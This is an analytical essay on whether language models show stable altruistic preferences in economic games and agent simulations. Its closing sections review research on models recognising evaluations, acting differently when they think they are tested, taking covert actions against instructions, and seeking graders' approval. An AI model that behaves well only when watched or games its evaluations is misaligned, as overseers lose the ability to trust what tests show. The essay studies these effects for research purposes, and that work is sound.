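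Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, had 225 agents choose where to live among nine blocks with room for 50 each. An agent's utility depends on ρ, the share of places in its block that are full, and equals 2ρ when ρ is at most 0.5 and 1.5 − ρ above that. Total utility is therefore highest when every block is half full, but residents are better off in a block slightly more than half full than in one slightly less than half full.

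If an agent moved from a block of 20 to a block of 30, its utility would rise from 0.80 to 0.88. Each of the 19 neighbours it left behind would lose 0.04, and each of the 30 new ones would lose 0.02, for a total loss of 1.36. By staying, the agent gives up 0.08 and spares the others a loss 17 times as large, so it needs to value their utility only about 6% as much as its own to prefer staying.

Agents running on o1-mini and o3-mini mostly put their own utility first, while those running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 accepted personal losses for the group. Li and colleagues call the second pattern an "inherent altruistic logic". But a model can give up very little of its own when its agent accepts a loss, and the prompt told the agents to consider both their own utility and the group's. The difference between the models could come from how they balanced the two.

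The stakes are higher in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), where agents can lose their place in a simulated community. Five agents share a fishery, and each needs seven units of fish per round. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch falls to 28 units, enough for four agents. The agents write laws as short programs and vote on them, and a law can remove a member. Agents often wrote a general rule and learned only from a preview whom it would remove.

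Seven of the eight models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, were less willing to vote for their own law when it would remove them than when it would remove another agent. Qwen 3.5 122B approved 85% of its own laws when they would remove another agent and 3% when they would remove it. The agents acted as though they had something to lose, although the community existed only in the simulation. But when Rehm kept a removal law the same and added short notes to the ballot, one sentence could raise votes for the agent's own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Appeals to the community raised willingness to remove oneself far more than willingness to remove others. People also respond to such appeals, but a concern for survival that one sentence can nearly eliminate looks more like part of a role than a settled preference.

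Interpreting a failure to help also requires a comparison in which the helper loses nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of a model held information that the others needed for their tasks. An agent lost nothing by sending it, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. When software made all the requests automatically, so that the agents mainly had to answer them, o3 achieved 15% of what full cooperation would have produced and Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 99%. When software instead answered every request, and the agents only had to make requests and submit finished tasks, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the rest of the work.

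o3 withheld help even when it had no interests of its own to protect. If sending information had carried a penalty, an experimenter might have concluded that o3 was protecting them. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of the models that had withheld information, which suggests that their choices respond to their own score, even though they gain nothing from a higher one.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna helped another agent on 86% of tasks when it had 15 turns, 43% when it had eight and none when it had four. An explicit instruction to help raised the last figure to 87%. An agent that gives some weight to another's task but more to its own would help less when it had fewer turns. However, the help in this study bypassed a required review, so declining to help wasn't necessarily selfish. The helpers also completed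 nearly all of their own tasks with 15 turns, so most of the help used turns they didn't need.

Even if helping had made an agent fail its task, the user who assigned the task would have borne much of the loss. To test for a sacrifice by the agent itself, an experimenter could give it spare turns with no assigned purpose and record what it does with them when nobody needs help. If it regularly used them for some activity, she could have another agent ask for help that would use them up. An agent that gave up its own activity more often when the other's need was greater would come much closer to making a sacrifice than a model that writes "5".

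## Whether the choices hold across wordings, games and real tasks

A preference has to carry over from one situation to another. If a model gives half of $10 to a stranger, or an agent gives up its spare turns once, we still don't know what it would do if the request were worded differently or the stakes were higher. This matters even to economists who infer preferences from choices alone, because they learn very little about the model from a choice that a trivial change in the prompt would reverse.

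### What stability requires

A model can have a stable preference and still make different choices. Suppose it gives a stranger $5 out of $10. If a researcher repeats the prompt and the model gives $4, the difference comes from the random selection of tokens. If it gives $2 when the prompt says "ten dollars" instead of "$10", the wording has changed the choice although the possible payoffs are the same. And if it gives $2 when the prompt adds that the stranger is a millionaire, it is responding to the stranger's wealth, which many other-regarding preferences depend on.

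Random variation in a system's choices is compatible with an other-regarding preference, since people also answer differently when asked the same question twice. Giving less to a millionaire is evidence for such a preference. Of these three results, only the change in choices when the amount is written as "ten dollars" counts against it.

A researcher can separate random variation from wording effects by using several wordings and repeating each one many times. If she repeats them equally often, then

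total variance = average variance within a wording + variance of the wordings' averages

Suppose a model always gives 50% under five wordings and always gives 20% under five others. The amount depends only on the wording, but the overall average of 35%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, looks like the behaviour of an undecided player. Repeating any one prompt a thousand times would not reveal the effect of wording, because the model gives the same amount every time.

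Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the preference. Someone who cares about human welfare will care whether the recipient is a person or a program, but someone who only dislikes unequal payoffs need not. Researchers therefore have to say which preference they are testing before they can call a change in the choice unreasonable.

### Wordings, units and system prompts

Einwiller and colleagues designed their dictator-game experiments to measure this kind of sensitivity. Alongside their ten neutral wordings, they tried eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, changing one of the three at a time. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split when the amount or unit changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 Mini were much more erratic, and Mixtral 8x7B was somewhat more so.

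Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the clearest effect of an irrelevant change in wording. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although these are two names for the same currency. It also tended to give a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. Other changes of unit are harder to judge. Some prompts replaced dollars with litres of water or kilograms of rice, and a player could reasonably share ten litres of water differently from $10.

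Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant." made little difference, except with Mixtral. Longer ones taken from commercial chatbots had more effect. DeepSeek's prompt made GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash more generous, while Claude's had little effect. The paper lists Llama 3 70B both among the models that became markedly more generous and among those that hardly changed. Readers can't easily tell which is right, because the paper plots the results without giving averages. The plots also pool the ten wordings, which hides how much of the spread is random. If a model makes a mistake when converting its own free-text answer into numbers, that could also look like an unstable preference.

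Polachek and colleagues made a smaller change in their ultimatum game. Every prompt began with a request to respond as if human, and one version repeated this request near the end. In their regressions, the repetition, which added no information about the payoffs, raised offers by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5 and 15 for GPT-4. It lowered them by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 answers. Since the models were asked to respond as humans, these shifts may reflect how they portray people more than their own preferences. If so, the offers made without the repetition are also poor evidence of those preferences.

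### Selfish and unselfish personas

A persona changes choices more than most rewording does. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's predecessor to Gemini) play trust games as selfish and as unselfish people. They compared the results with those of 82 women, grouped by how much each had given in a dictator game. The table shows the share of the available points that each player sent or returned in a single round. A few figures are calculated from the percentage differences the researchers report.

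| Player | Selfish: sent | Unselfish: sent | Selfish: returned | Unselfish: returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% | 7% | 50% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% | 0% | 38% |
| Bard | 49% | 66% | 17% | 37% |
| People | 49% | 66% | 18% | 20% |

Changing the persona made 2 to 2.5 times as much difference as changing the model. These answers were collected between November 2023 and January 2024, so they come from very old systems, but the pattern also appears in a later model. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave 49.1% as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% as a "selfish" one, with no other change to the prompt. Without either word it gave 46.4%, close to the amount it gave as a "generous" decision maker.

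This is different from the Bitcoin result, because a model that follows instructions should act selfishly when told to. If there is a preference here, it seems to belong to the character, and the character's own choices may not be stable. Claude's selfish sender gave 20% in the single round but 66% at the start of a six-round game. A selfish person might do the same to encourage later repayments. But the sender did not keep to this apparent strategy when the rules changed slightly so that a die roll could end the game early. It then gave only 18%, although most of these games would still last several rounds.

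*Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) also varied personas and framings in dictator games. The effects differed between models, even within the same family, with no clear pattern. How a persona affects one model may therefore be weak evidence of how it affects another.

### Stakes

People respond to how much money is at stake. In the Indian field experiment that Polachek and colleagues used as their benchmark, average ultimatum offers fell from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000. The models' responses were less orderly. The table shows the average share that four models gave in the dictator game, based on up to 300 answers at each stake.

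| Stake in rupees | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 | Kimi K1.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 46% | 25% | 50% |
| 200 | 48% | 39% | 47% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 13% | 31% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 45% | 35% |
| 200,000 | 49% | 47% | 25% | 50% |

(The appendix gives the technical name of GPT-5 for the model that the study calls GPT-5.1, so its exact identity is uncertain.)

GPT-4's choices are very stable. Sonnet 4.5's are not, but random variation can't be the reason, because it gave the same answer all 300 times at every stake except 20,000 rupees. The spread of its answers at that stake is what we would see if it gave 20% half the time and 50% the other half. Half the prompts described the player as already owning 493 rupees and half as owning nothing, so that detail may have decided the answer.

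A utility function could still fit Sonnet 4.5's averages. The amount it gave rose with the pot, from 10 rupees out of 20 to 100,000 out of 200,000, and choices that differ only in the size of the pot can't contradict each other. But it's hard to think of a concern for the recipient, or for fairness, that would lead it to give half of 200 rupees, a fifth of 2,000 and half of 200,000.

GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 also offered about 15 percentage points less in the ultimatum game when they already had 493 rupees, while prior wealth made no significant difference to people's offers. Someone who cares about the recipient would usually offer more when richer. The lower offers aren't a contradiction, though, because a richer proposer might also be more willing to risk rejection.

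### Adding a veto

Five of the ten models generally gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game, where the other player could reject the offer. GPT-4 gave about half as a dictator but offered only 17% to 32% in the ultimatum game.

GPT-4's lower offers in the ultimatum game are difficult to reconcile with any preference about payoffs. If it prefers an even split to keeping 80%, it should prefer it in both games. Offering less in the ultimatum game gives it a division it likes less if the responder accepts, and nothing if she refuses. Lower offers are also no more likely to be accepted. A proposer might feel less responsible for someone who can protect herself by refusing, but that would be a preference about how an outcome comes about, and it would need its own test. A simpler explanation may be that the ultimatum prompt explains at length why a responder should accept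 any positive amount.

*How does AI Distribute the pie?* varied the stakes, the opponent and the model's role in ultimatum games. Six models played for themselves or advised a person, and the opponent was another person or an AI. For most models, answers to the same prompt varied so little that the researchers cut the repetitions from 100 to 50. Answers varied much more between prompts. The table shows approximate offers for two models, calculated from the researchers' regressions, as the pot grows from $10 to $10,000.

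| Proposer and responder | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays an AI | 54% to 6% | 50% to 5% |
| Model plays a person | 50% to 50% | 11% to 29% |
| Model advises a person playing an AI | 10% to 10% | 0% to 86% |
| Model advises a person playing a person | 49% to 46% | 0% to 7% |

The DeepSeek model offers about half to a person, whatever the stakes and whoever the proposer is, and usually offers less to an AI. This could be reasonable sensitivity to context, since a player might care more about people than programs, or expect people to reject unequal offers. Gemma 3's choices are much harder to explain. It advised a person to offer an AI almost nothing out of $10 but most of $10,000, yet when it played as an AI itself, the share it offered fell as the stakes rose.

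Llama 3.3 70B was even less consistent. It offered about 92% of a $10 pot when it played for itself and 20% when it advised a person, a larger gap than the role effects in Cook and colleagues' dictator games. When it played another AI for $10,000, it offered nearly the whole pot as proposer but demanded at least 53% as responder. Fear of rejection can't explain the offer, because the proposer would keep almost nothing even if the responder accepted.

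In the Fehr-Schmidt function, giving nearly everything away requires an α (aversion to being behind) below −0.5. Refusing 40% requires an α above 2, since accepting would give the responder 0.4 of the pot and leave them behind by 0.2. Reciprocity could explain a difference between the two roles, since someone might be generous and still punish stinginess in others. But Llama 3.3 70B would accept about 2% of a $10 pot in the same setting. In the Indian experiment, people became less likely to refuse low offers when refusing cost them more.

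### Harder tasks

*Prosocial When Simple and Cold-Hearted When Complex*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Xianghua Wu, reports that AI systems act less prosocially when tasks are more complex. This change doesn't by itself rule out an other-regarding preference, because a player who wants equal payoffs may miscalculate, as in the multiplier test.

If a model wants a fair outcome but calculates it badly, it should sometimes give too much and sometimes too little. A consistent shift towards selfish answers on complicated prompts suggests something else, such as a habit of sharing evenly that only simple prompts trigger. If the model can calculate the payoffs correctly in a separate conversation but still chooses selfishly in the hard version, difficulty alone would not explain the choice.

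### Whether one preference fits both the dictator and trust games

Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 46.4% as dictator but 16.4% as the investor in Zhang and colleagues' trust game. This drop allows a more exact test.

The trust prompt did not mention any starting money for the other player, so sending $16.40 out of $100 leaves the model with $83.60 and the other player with $49.20, before any return. The table compares this split with four preferences that could each produce an average gift of about $46.40 in the dictator game.

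| Preference | Amount sent if nothing comes back |
|---|---|
| Maximises own payoff^0.536 × other's payoff^0.464 | $46.40 |
| Inequality averse (linear Fehr-Schmidt) | at least $23.20 |
| Keeps the two payoffs in a fixed ratio | $22.40 |
| Wants the other player to have roughly $46 to $50 | $15.50 to $16.70 |

The first of these players spends the same share of her budget on the other person whatever the multiplier, so she would send far too much.

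An inequality-averse player gives either nothing or half as dictator, so an average of $46.40 means giving half about 93% of the time. Giving requires a β (aversion to being ahead) of 0.5 in the dictator game but only 0.25 in the trust game, because the gift is tripled. Anyone who gives half as dictator should therefore also send the $25 that equalises the payoffs in the trust game. Even if everyone else sent nothing, the average would be about $23.20 (93% of $25).

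The fixed-ratio player keeps $1.155 for each dollar the other player gets, which is the ratio of $53.60 to $46.40. In the trust game, she sends $22.40, the amount s for which 100 − s = 1.155 × 3s. Under all four preferences, expecting some money back would raise the amount sent, so that expectation can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B sent so little.

Only the last preference fits. A player who cares a lot about the recipient until the recipient has nearly $50, and much less after that, would give about $46 as dictator and about $16 when the experimenter triples the gift. This is a well-behaved other-regarding preference, and it resembles a wish to meet someone's needs. The two choices don't contradict each other, since the average outcome is better for both players in the trust game than in the dictator game.

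However, I constructed this preference to fit two numbers, so the fit is weak evidence that the model has it. The preference predicts a gift of about $12 when the experimenter multiplies gifts by 4, and about $5 when the multiplier is 10. Zhang and colleagues ran versions with both multipliers but don't report the average gifts. The 16.4% is also an average, so it could match the prediction even if Llama 3.1 8B put most of its probability on $10 and some on $50. The change from "divide" to "send" could also explain the drop without any preference.

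### Choices, word associations and self-reports

If a model had a general concern for others, we might also expect different kinds of measurement to detect it. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared three measures in 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

- In a word-association test, each model sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that it linked every positive word with others and every negative word with the self, the average was 0.87.
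- In 17 forced choices, each model picked a selfish or an unselfish option. It picked the unselfish one 65.6% of the time on average, with a range from 48% to 85%.
- In a questionnaire, each model rated how well statements about altruism described it. The average was 77.5% of the maximum.

The word test for people measures how quickly they respond, which Andric could not do with language models. The version for models mainly measures whether a model knows what the words mean, so it's unsurprising that the scores were nearly all high and hardly predicted the choices (correlation 0.22). Self-reports correlated with choices at 0.36, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

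Noisy measures also make a correlation look weaker than it is. If each measure had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 means no measurement error, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.36. Andric doesn't report reliabilities, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the study can't establish that self-reports and choices are unrelated.

Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism, because 77.5% is higher than 65.6%. I don't think the two numbers are comparable. The first is a position on a rating scale, and the second depends on which dilemmas the researcher included. In one dilemma, the model chooses between waiting for help and swimming out to a drowning stranger, and waiting might be the sensible advice. Replacing a few hard dilemmas with easier ones would shrink the gap without any change in the models. The choices were also framed as advice to a friend, so the model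 gave up nothing by making them, and they may reflect what it thinks the friend should do.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Andric offered a selfish option, an even split and an unselfish option, and every model he tried chose the even split every time. Differences between the models appeared only when he removed it. Researchers who offer an even split may therefore miss real differences in how models treat other people's interests.

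*Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* (Plebe, 2026) used tests further removed from economic games. Nineteen models completed a questionnaire about trusting others and then decided which agents to entrust with tasks in three simulated scenarios. Their questionnaire answers did not predict how readily they delegated. Llama 2 7B reported low trust but delegated freely, while Qwen 2.5 7B reported high trust but delegated cautiously. More capable models such as GPT-4o mini adjusted their decisions to evidence about each agent's competence.

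These results are a good reason to distrust what models report about themselves. They are weaker evidence about other-regarding preferences, because someone can delegate a task purely to get it done well. Plebe also compared delegation with a questionnaire, not with choices in a trust game, so we can't tell from the study whether those choices would have predicted delegation.

### From games to longer tasks

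No one seems to have published a direct test of whether models' choices in economic games predict how they treat others in longer agent tasks. Such a test would measure the same models in both settings and check whether those that were more generous in the games also helped more in the tasks when helping meant giving something up.

Comparing separate studies gives only a hint of whether a model's choices hold across tasks. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in 1,500 dictator games in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, but DeepSeek-R1 agents accepted personal losses for the group in Li and colleagues' housing simulation. Predicting the second result from the first would have led to the wrong answer. The prompts also differed, however. The dictator prompt stated that offering the minimum earns the most, while the housing prompt instructed agents to consider the group's utility, so DeepSeek-R1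 may simply have followed the prompt both times.

A useful test would need to remove such hints from both settings and include many models that differ from one another, since ten versions from one developer are closer to one observation than to ten. It should also compare the games with a simpler predictor of helping, such as how closely each model follows instructions. If that predictor did just as well, the generosity measured in the games would add nothing to the prediction.

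### How far the comparison with people helps

Defenders of behavioural evidence can reply that people would fail many of these tests. We saw that dictators give less when they could also take, and that changing one verb can change their choices. Among Ou and colleagues' human players, the women who had been unselfish as dictators sent more as investors than the selfish women did, but they were hardly more generous as trustees, returning 20% in a single round compared with the selfish women's 18%.

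Games also poorly predict how people behave outside the laboratory. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez had the same participants play several games and face situations in the field where they could give or help. The games poorly explained both what participants did in the field and what they reported having done in the past. But we don't conclude from this that people have no concern for others.

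This reply counts against the claim that a single framing effect proves a model has no preferences. If preferences had to be perfectly stable, hardly any person would have them either. The reply also suggests that games sometimes fail to predict other behaviour because they leave out most of what makes people help each other, such as friendship and visible need.

If generous choices in a dictator game predict little about how a person will act elsewhere, we shouldn't expect them to predict more about a language model. With people, we can also use years of observing how they treat friends and strangers. Nobody has a comparable record for most models, and developers often replace a model within months.

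The causes of the instability may also differ between people and models. Researchers usually see each person make only a few choices, so some of the weak correlations in human studies come from random variation. They can ask a model the same question 300 times and average most of that variation away. When Sonnet 4.5 gives half of 200 rupees every time and a fifth of 2,000 every time, random variation can't explain the difference. People also respond to wording, but they can infer something from a word like "steal" about how others will see the choice. Changing "Bitcoin" to "BTC" gives a player no new information.

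## Whether the model is choosing or recognising a test

Small changes in wording may also affect whether a model recognises the game from its training data. A model may give a generous answer without any concern for the recipient, because it recalls a published result, expects people to approve of the answer, confuses the rules with those of another game, or recognises that someone is testing it. If any of these explanations is right, giving should fall after a change to the experiment, and the change is different for each explanation.

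| Explanation | Giving should fall if |
|---|---|
| Recalls a published result | the model has never read about a game like this one |
| Seeks approval | the people it wants to please would prefer it to keep the money |
| Misreads the rules | it understands that the recipient can't punish a low offer |
| Recognises a test | it believes that the choice is real |

A model that wants the recipient to have the money should go on giving after all four changes.

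Recognising a test does not by itself give a model a motive for its choice. People who play the dictator game in a laboratory know that it is an experiment, and some may still care about the recipient. The important question is whether the model would have chosen differently if it had believed the situation was real.

### Recall and misreading

When Cook and colleagues asked models to explain their dictator-game offers, the explanations often mentioned fairness and research on the ultimatum game. In the job-search task from the same study, many models immediately identified the prompt as the McCall search problem, a standard exercise in economics.

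Recall alone doesn't predict an even split, though. Half is the most common offer in the ultimatum game, but it isn't the average gift in the dictator game. Phi 4's explanation that offers of about 40% are commonly accepted seems to come from ultimatum research. Phi 4 also described its offer as "maximizing my share".

Under the rules in the prompt, an offer of 40% doesn't maximise Phi 4's share. With a pot of $510, Phi 4 keeps $306 if the user accepts and all $510 if the user refuses, so a selfish player would hope for a refusal. Taken at face value, Phi 4's explanation describes a partly selfish player who has misunderstood the game. If so, the offer is poor evidence of altruism, because a purely selfish proposer in an ultimatum game might also offer that much.

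Other models made similar mistakes. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, correctly wrote that it would keep the whole pot if the user refused. It still offered 45%, partly so that "both parties have an incentive to accept the offer". Gemma 3 explained its tiny offers by writing "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing", although it didn't need its offers to be accepted either. Models can therefore misread the game in the same way whether they make generous or selfish offers.

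Misreading the game doesn't explain every generous result. GPT-4 gave more in the dictator game than it offered in Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum game, so mistaking the dictator game for the ultimatum game would have lowered its gifts.

Recall also doesn't fully explain the models' offers, because Phi 4 and Gemma 3 both referred to the literature, yet one offered about half and the other nothing. A person who has studied the dictator game still has to decide how much to give, and knowing the usual results doesn't mean she has no preference. The recall explanation is convincing only if the model would have answered differently without that knowledge.

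### Disguised games

To reduce the influence of such knowledge, Cook and colleagues rewrote the dictator game as other kinds of transaction. In one version, the user has brought home Japanese yen and can exchange them for their full value, say $510. An acquaintance wants to buy the yen, and the user asks the model what discount to offer. A 40% discount costs the user $204 and saves the acquaintance the same amount. If the acquaintance refuses, the user still gets $510, so the payoffs match those of the original game. In another version, a landlord decides how much to reduce a tenant's rent.

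The disguised prompts ask for advice, so the fairest comparison is with the ordinary prompt in which the model advises Player A. The table gives approximate offers, calculated from the study's regressions, for cases where the model did not have to explain its answer.

| Model | Ordinary game | Currency exchange | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% | 22% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 53% | 16% |
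| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Three of the four models that gave something in the ordinary game gave less in the currency exchange. OLMo 2's offer fell further, to about 17%, when it had to give reasons. The comparison may understate the drop, because only the ordinary prompt reminded the model that Player A wanted as many points as possible. Cook and colleagues read the models' reasoning and suggest that the disguise works partly by directing models away from the research literature. That supports the recall explanation for these three models, but not for Phi 4, whose offer barely changed.

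The two Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the currency exchange, but this result is less informative than it looks because both models had already recommended almost nothing when they advised Player A in the ordinary game.

In the landlord version, Gemma 3's offer rose from 0% to 13%. The five models' offers had ranged from 0% to 53% in the ordinary game, but here they all recommended between 13% and 26%. Perhaps a rent reduction of that size sounds normal. If so, the disguise replaced one familiar answer with another, and the new offers may be no better evidence of the models' preferences than the old ones were.

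### Whether the recipient is still there

A disguise can also reduce giving by removing the person who would benefit. In a third version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount on a position worth $201,000. Someone who would share $10 with a stranger has little reason to give money to a financial institution, so we would expect an offer of zero even from a player who really cares about other people.

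The exchange with an acquaintance is a better test, because a person still gains from the discount. When Cook and colleagues replaced the acquaintance with the user's best friend, the recommended discount changed by about 2 percentage points or less in every model, and the change was not statistically significant in any model that gave a discount. This is a little surprising if the models were thinking about the recipient, since most people would probably recommend a better price for a best friend. But each model gave only 80 answers, and for OLMo 2 the data are compatible with a discount between 7 points smaller and 11 points larger.

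The currency version also changes who owns the money. The yen belong to the user, while the pot in the ordinary game belongs to nobody until the players divide it. A fair-minded person might split a windfall evenly and still charge an acquaintance the market rate. An experimenter could test how much of the drop comes from ownership by having people play the same disguised games. If their giving fell as much as OLMo 2's, the drop would not be evidence that OLMo 2 had merely been recalling the dictator game.

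### Giving when nobody can see

The disguises also increase the social distance between the players, which tends to make people give less. The best-known evidence comes from the double-blind dictator games that Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith published with Keith Shachat in 1994 and extended in 1996. "Double-blind" here means that neither the recipient nor the experimenter could find out what a particular dictator had given.

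Most dictators received an envelope containing ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, but some envelopes held only blank slips. Each dictator privately took out any ten of the twenty items and sealed the rest inside for the recipient, so every returned envelope was equally thick. Even when an envelope came back without money, the researchers could not tell whether the person who sealed it had chosen to give nothing. About two-thirds of the dictators gave nothing, compared with 36% across the experiments in Engel's meta-study. Giving rose when the researchers weakened the anonymity.

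This suggests that much ordinary giving depends on someone being able to see it. But in 1998 Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Rami Zwick found that being observed by the experimenter had no effect on giving, and thought that differences in the written instructions might explain the earlier results. Even in studies of people, it is hard to change who is watching without also changing how participants understand the game.

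Cook and colleagues think models may also give answers that people will approve of. They cite a 2024 study by Salecha and others in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone would judge its answers. Mistral Small 3.2 offered less to the user than to Player B, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because Llama 4 Maverick did the opposite and a reader can also approve of generosity to somebody else.

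A double-blind game is hard to arrange for a language model. A person can see that her envelope is sealed. An experimenter can tell a model that software will make the payment and delete its answer, but the model can't check this, and someone usually does read the answer.

### How often models recognise tests

Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025. A follow-up paper, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), traced the behaviour to one stretch of the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. During that stretch, the share of samples in which the model identified a test of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6%, while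 the share stayed at zero on tests of its abilities.

This contrast matters for economic games because a dictator game looks more like a test of good conduct than of skill. The scenarios Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined closely included a repeated prisoner's dilemma, another standard game, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. They also looked for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. Reviewers confirmed it in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies sampled from ordinary use. The rates come from different models, so we can't compare them directly, but a model may well treat an experiment differently from a normal request.

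Developers report similar findings in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the model's evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded "significant, and not always verbalized", as in Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed evaluation awareness in writing significantly more than earlier models did. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and readers should interpret it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

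If models always wrote down when they recognised a test, these rates would be too low to explain most even splits. Suppose a model gives half when it recognises a test and nothing otherwise. Its average gift would be about 10% if it recognised 20.6% of tests, and about 21% if it recognised 41.1%. To give half nearly every time, such a model would have to recognise nearly every test, mostly without writing that it had. That is possible, especially since a standard dictator game may be easier to recognise than the scenarios behind these figures, but models' written statements alone can't show that it happens.

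### Whether recognition changes generosity

There is better evidence that awareness of being tested affects harmful behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes two experiments from the September 2025 study. A model took more covert actions against its instructions when the researchers removed passages about being tested from its reasoning, and fewer when they inserted such passages. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests.

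Test awareness doesn't always make models better behaved. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering models towards test awareness made them more willing to carry out harmful tasks that were plainly hypothetical. On realistic tasks, the direction of the effect differed between models. Researchers therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's measured generosity.

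No published experiment seems to test whether awareness of being tested changes a model's choices in a dictator or trust game. The closest is *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), in which models estimated obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user told the model that an estimate above a certain threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and one below it would send the money to a bad cause. In half of the trials, the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should fall on the good side half the time.

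Most models gave estimates on the good side more often than that, although the user had asked for the most accurate estimate. The researchers then told some of the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior". The bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro now slightly favoured the bad side.

Awareness thus made these models less likely to bring about the donation. This makes sense if they were trying to give the answer an evaluator would want, which here would presumably be an honest estimate. In a dictator game, an evaluator seems more likely to want a generous split, so the same tendency could increase giving. An experimenter could test this prediction by adding the same sentence to a dictator-game prompt.

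Betley and colleagues argue that hidden awareness is unlikely to have caused the original bias, because a model that already knew about the test would not have reacted to being told. This argument is stronger against full awareness than against a vague suspicion. The sentence telling the model about the test might also have worked as a reminder to be careful. But asking for an unbiased answer had little effect on Opus 4.7, so for that model, mentioning an evaluation seems to have had an additional effect.

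### Better tests and what they leave open

A model is less likely to recall an answer to a game it hasn't seen before. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) used an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, to write new stories with the structure of the dictator and ultimatum games, each offering a generous, an equal and a stingy split. Researchers can produce many stories this way, but a capable model might still recognise the structure. Unfamiliar payoffs make a memorised answer less useful, but the model's choice could still come from a wish for approval.

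Comprehension questions can detect misreadings. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published economic experiments on language models and found that nearly all lacked both worked examples and questions to check understanding. An experimenter could ask how much the model would keep if the recipient refused, then exclude models that answer wrongly or analyse them separately. That question might not have caught Mistral Small 3.1, which stated the rule correctly before reasoning as though it needed the user's acceptance. Comprehension questions also make it more obvious that the task is an experiment.

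Researchers could test for approval-seeking by changing what a model believes people reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind. In the dictator game, an experimenter might give one copy of a model the belief that graders reward even splits, and another the belief that they reward keeping the money. If the first copy gave much more than the second, the model would mostly be doing what it expected graders to reward. If both copies still gave money away, approval from graders would be a much weaker explanation, though the model might still be following a norm of fairness.

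Realistic tasks should make a test harder to recognise, but they are difficult to build. Hobbhahn recalls a scenario involving the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model being tested rejected the premise that a model called o4 existed, so his team had to change the scenario until it seemed plausible. Accurate details can therefore make a test seem less realistic to a model whose training data is out of date. The system prompt also affects results. In the donation experiment, adding the one from Anthropic's own chatbot cut the bias by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a test without that prompt may be a poor guide to how the chatbot behaves.

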